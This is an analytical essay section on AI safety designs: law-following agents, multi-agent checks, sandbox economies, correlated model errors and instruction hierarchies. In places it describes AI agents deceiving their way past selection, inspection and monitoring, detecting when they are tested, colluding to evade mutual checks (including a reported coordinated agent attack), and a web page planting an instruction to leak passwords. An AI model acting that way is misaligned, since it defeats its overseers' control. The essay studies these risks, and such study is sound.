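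*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to serve their principals but refuse to break a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. The paper calls agents without this limit AI henchmen. Human officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders, and a government staffed by AI henchmen would lose that check. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) explains that the proposal gives agents legal duties without the full rights of a legal person.

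This meets part of Waser's objection to a single supergoal, because the machine can have a reason to reject an action even when the action serves its goal. O'Keefe and colleagues also think laws are more legitimate than values chosen by AI companies. In early 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, and critics accused the company of imposing its employees' politics. In a republic, by contrast, elected representatives make the laws, and courts settle disputes about what they mean. But in a dictatorship, the same design would make machines enforce whatever the dictator enacted.

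O'Keefe and colleagues don't want law to be the only limit. They acknowledge that many immoral acts are legal and that the law sometimes compels people to support things they think immoral. A reader commenting on *Learning societal values from law* adds that laws can be inconsistent and that a machine may understand what people want without caring about it. The second point was also the usual reply to Loosemore.

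The main technical weakness is that developers would have to instil obedience with their existing training methods, which O'Keefe and colleagues concede give no strong guarantee. If the same training is meant to make a machine both loyal and law-abiding, one failure may damage both traits. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore propose testing agents before allowing them into high-stakes government roles. Lawsuits afterwards would be a weak substitute, because lawbreaking can be hard to detect and governments often have immunity. The tests add a check from outside the machine, as long as it can't tell when it is being tested.

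### Many machines, many purposes

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann compare the search for a perfect top-level goal to the old political question of who should rule. They think political philosophy improved when people asked instead whether there had to be a single ruler. In their view, civilisation already works like a superintelligence, and it is fairly safe because it has no single goal. People and institutions with different aims make deals that benefit both sides, and nobody can dominate.

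They apply this to the case that worried Yudkowsky, in which one machine suddenly pulls ahead. They argue that if its designers can control it well enough to give it the right goal, the designers can also stop it from taking over, and should then use the breakthrough to give many parties machines that serve different purposes and check each other. Nobody would then need to settle what humanity wants. But the designers would have to share their breakthrough with rivals, and machines copied from one design could have the same flaws even if they had different goals.

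Peterson and colleagues would also surround each agent with several weak safeguards. The person in charge selects the agent carefully, inspects its workings, limits what it can access, explains the request clearly, rewards cooperation and monitors the results. If each technique independently missed 30% of dangerous agents, all six together would miss fewer than one in a thousand. But the failures may not be independent. An agent that is good at deception might get past the selection, inspection and monitoring with the same trick, and a hostile agent would look for a single action that defeats every safeguard.

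Insecure software is another shared weakness. Peterson and colleagues admit that any system of machines policing each other is only as secure as the computers it runs on, and that most of the world's software rests on insecure foundations. They would gradually replace that software. Their best example of a safer alternative is seL4, an operating system core that has a formal proof of security and withstood a simulated attack. The proof still assumes that the hardware behaves as its designers describe.

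Eric Drexler has proposed dividing the work as well as the power. People would use many powerful services, each limited to a particular kind of task, instead of one machine that can do everything. A translation service does not need to control a power station, so a mistake in its goal can do less damage. But someone can connect the services. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers the possibility that general intelligence will first appear in a group of limited agents with complementary skills, without any single agent having it. Testing the agents one at a time would not reveal what the group can do.

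In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues propose sandbox economies, controlled markets in which AI agents trade under rules, with audits, reputations and human oversight. They write that the barriers between such a market and the ordinary economy can be more or less open, and suggest that high-risk industries might first test their agents in a closed market. A closed market is safer for outsiders but less useful to them, so its operators have a reason to open it.

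Competition can make everyone less safe too. Suppose ten companies each run a powerful system, and each can spend 3 million on a precaution that saves every company 1 million by making a shared disaster less likely. If all ten pay, each spends 3 million and gains 10 million. But a company's own precaution saves it only 1 million, so it does better by leaving the spending to the others. If they all reason this way, nobody pays. Leibo and colleagues call this the free-rider problem. The companies could solve it by agreeing on a penalty, if someone could enforce it on all ten.

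Trying to create a balance of power may itself be dangerous. Peterson and colleagues, writing about defences against advanced nanotechnology, describe a "Hobbesian Trap" in which even peaceful rivals may strike first because each fears that the other will. They see no simple answer. Developers close to a decisive lead in AI might face the same temptation to strike first.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

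How well several models can check each other depends on how often they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The models' errors were correlated, and substantially more so for models that were accurate or that shared a developer or an underlying design. A company that uses one of its best models to monitor another may therefore get much less protection than it expects.

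Voting among models helps less when they make the same mistakes. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent mistakes, the majority would be right on about 99.6% of questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on only 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

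These were mistakes of knowledge, and they don't show that models would share a dangerous goal. But they matter for law-following AI, because several machines checking whether a plan is legal might all misread the law in the same way.

Machines meant to check each other can also cooperate to evade those checks. METR reported in August 2026 that hundreds of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had coordinated in the July attack on Hugging Face.

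### Two safeguards in one model

Anthropic built a form of redundancy into the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. It wants Claude both to have good values and to support human oversight, and for now it gives oversight the higher priority. Support for oversight should let people correct bad values that training produced without anyone noticing, and good values should still keep Claude from harming people if its support for oversight fails. The constitution also absolutely prohibits a few actions, such as helping to make weapons that could cause mass casualties.

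Using both is more robust than relying on either alone, but the same company trains both into the same network. Anthropic's own experiments with cheating on programming tasks showed how widely one fault in training can spread, so a single fault could realistically cause both to fail. Safeguards outside the model, such as limits on what it can access, would at least not depend on its training going well.

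OpenAI's Model Spec resolves conflicts between instructions by ranking them. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by instructions from developers who build products with the model, then those from users, and finally default behaviour that the others can change. Text the model finds, such as an instruction on a web page to send someone the user's passwords, has no authority by itself.

A ranking determines which instruction the model follows when instructions conflict, which a loose collection of norms does not. But the highest-ranked rules then take priority over everything else, as a supergoal does. If one of OpenAI's highest rules is mistaken, developers and users can't override it. OpenAI can still rewrite the rule, whereas a machine that protects its supergoal would not allow anyone to change that goal.

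### Who writes the shared rules?

Each of these proposals still needs some rules that everybody shares. *Law-Following AI 1*, an early version of O'Keefe's proposal, proposes that machines follow a defined set of human rules rather than every existing law, so somebody has to choose the set. Somebody also has to set the terms of Tomašev's markets and decide which answers fall within the reasonable range for an Overton-pluralistic model. *Positive Alignment* (2026) raises the question of how communities with different ideas of a good life could become real authors of the models that serve them, which would take more than being able to adjust the tone of a company's model.

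Pluralists can answer that shared rules need not belong to one person or be permanent. A legislature can amend a law, a court can strike it down, and voters can replace the legislature. Each may catch a mistake the others missed, unless they all rely on the same machine for advice.

Speed is harder to deal with, because passing a law usually takes months or years and a machine may find a gap in it within minutes. People would need a way to suspend a system while they argued about the rules, and they would have to decide in advance who could suspend it and who could overrule that decision.
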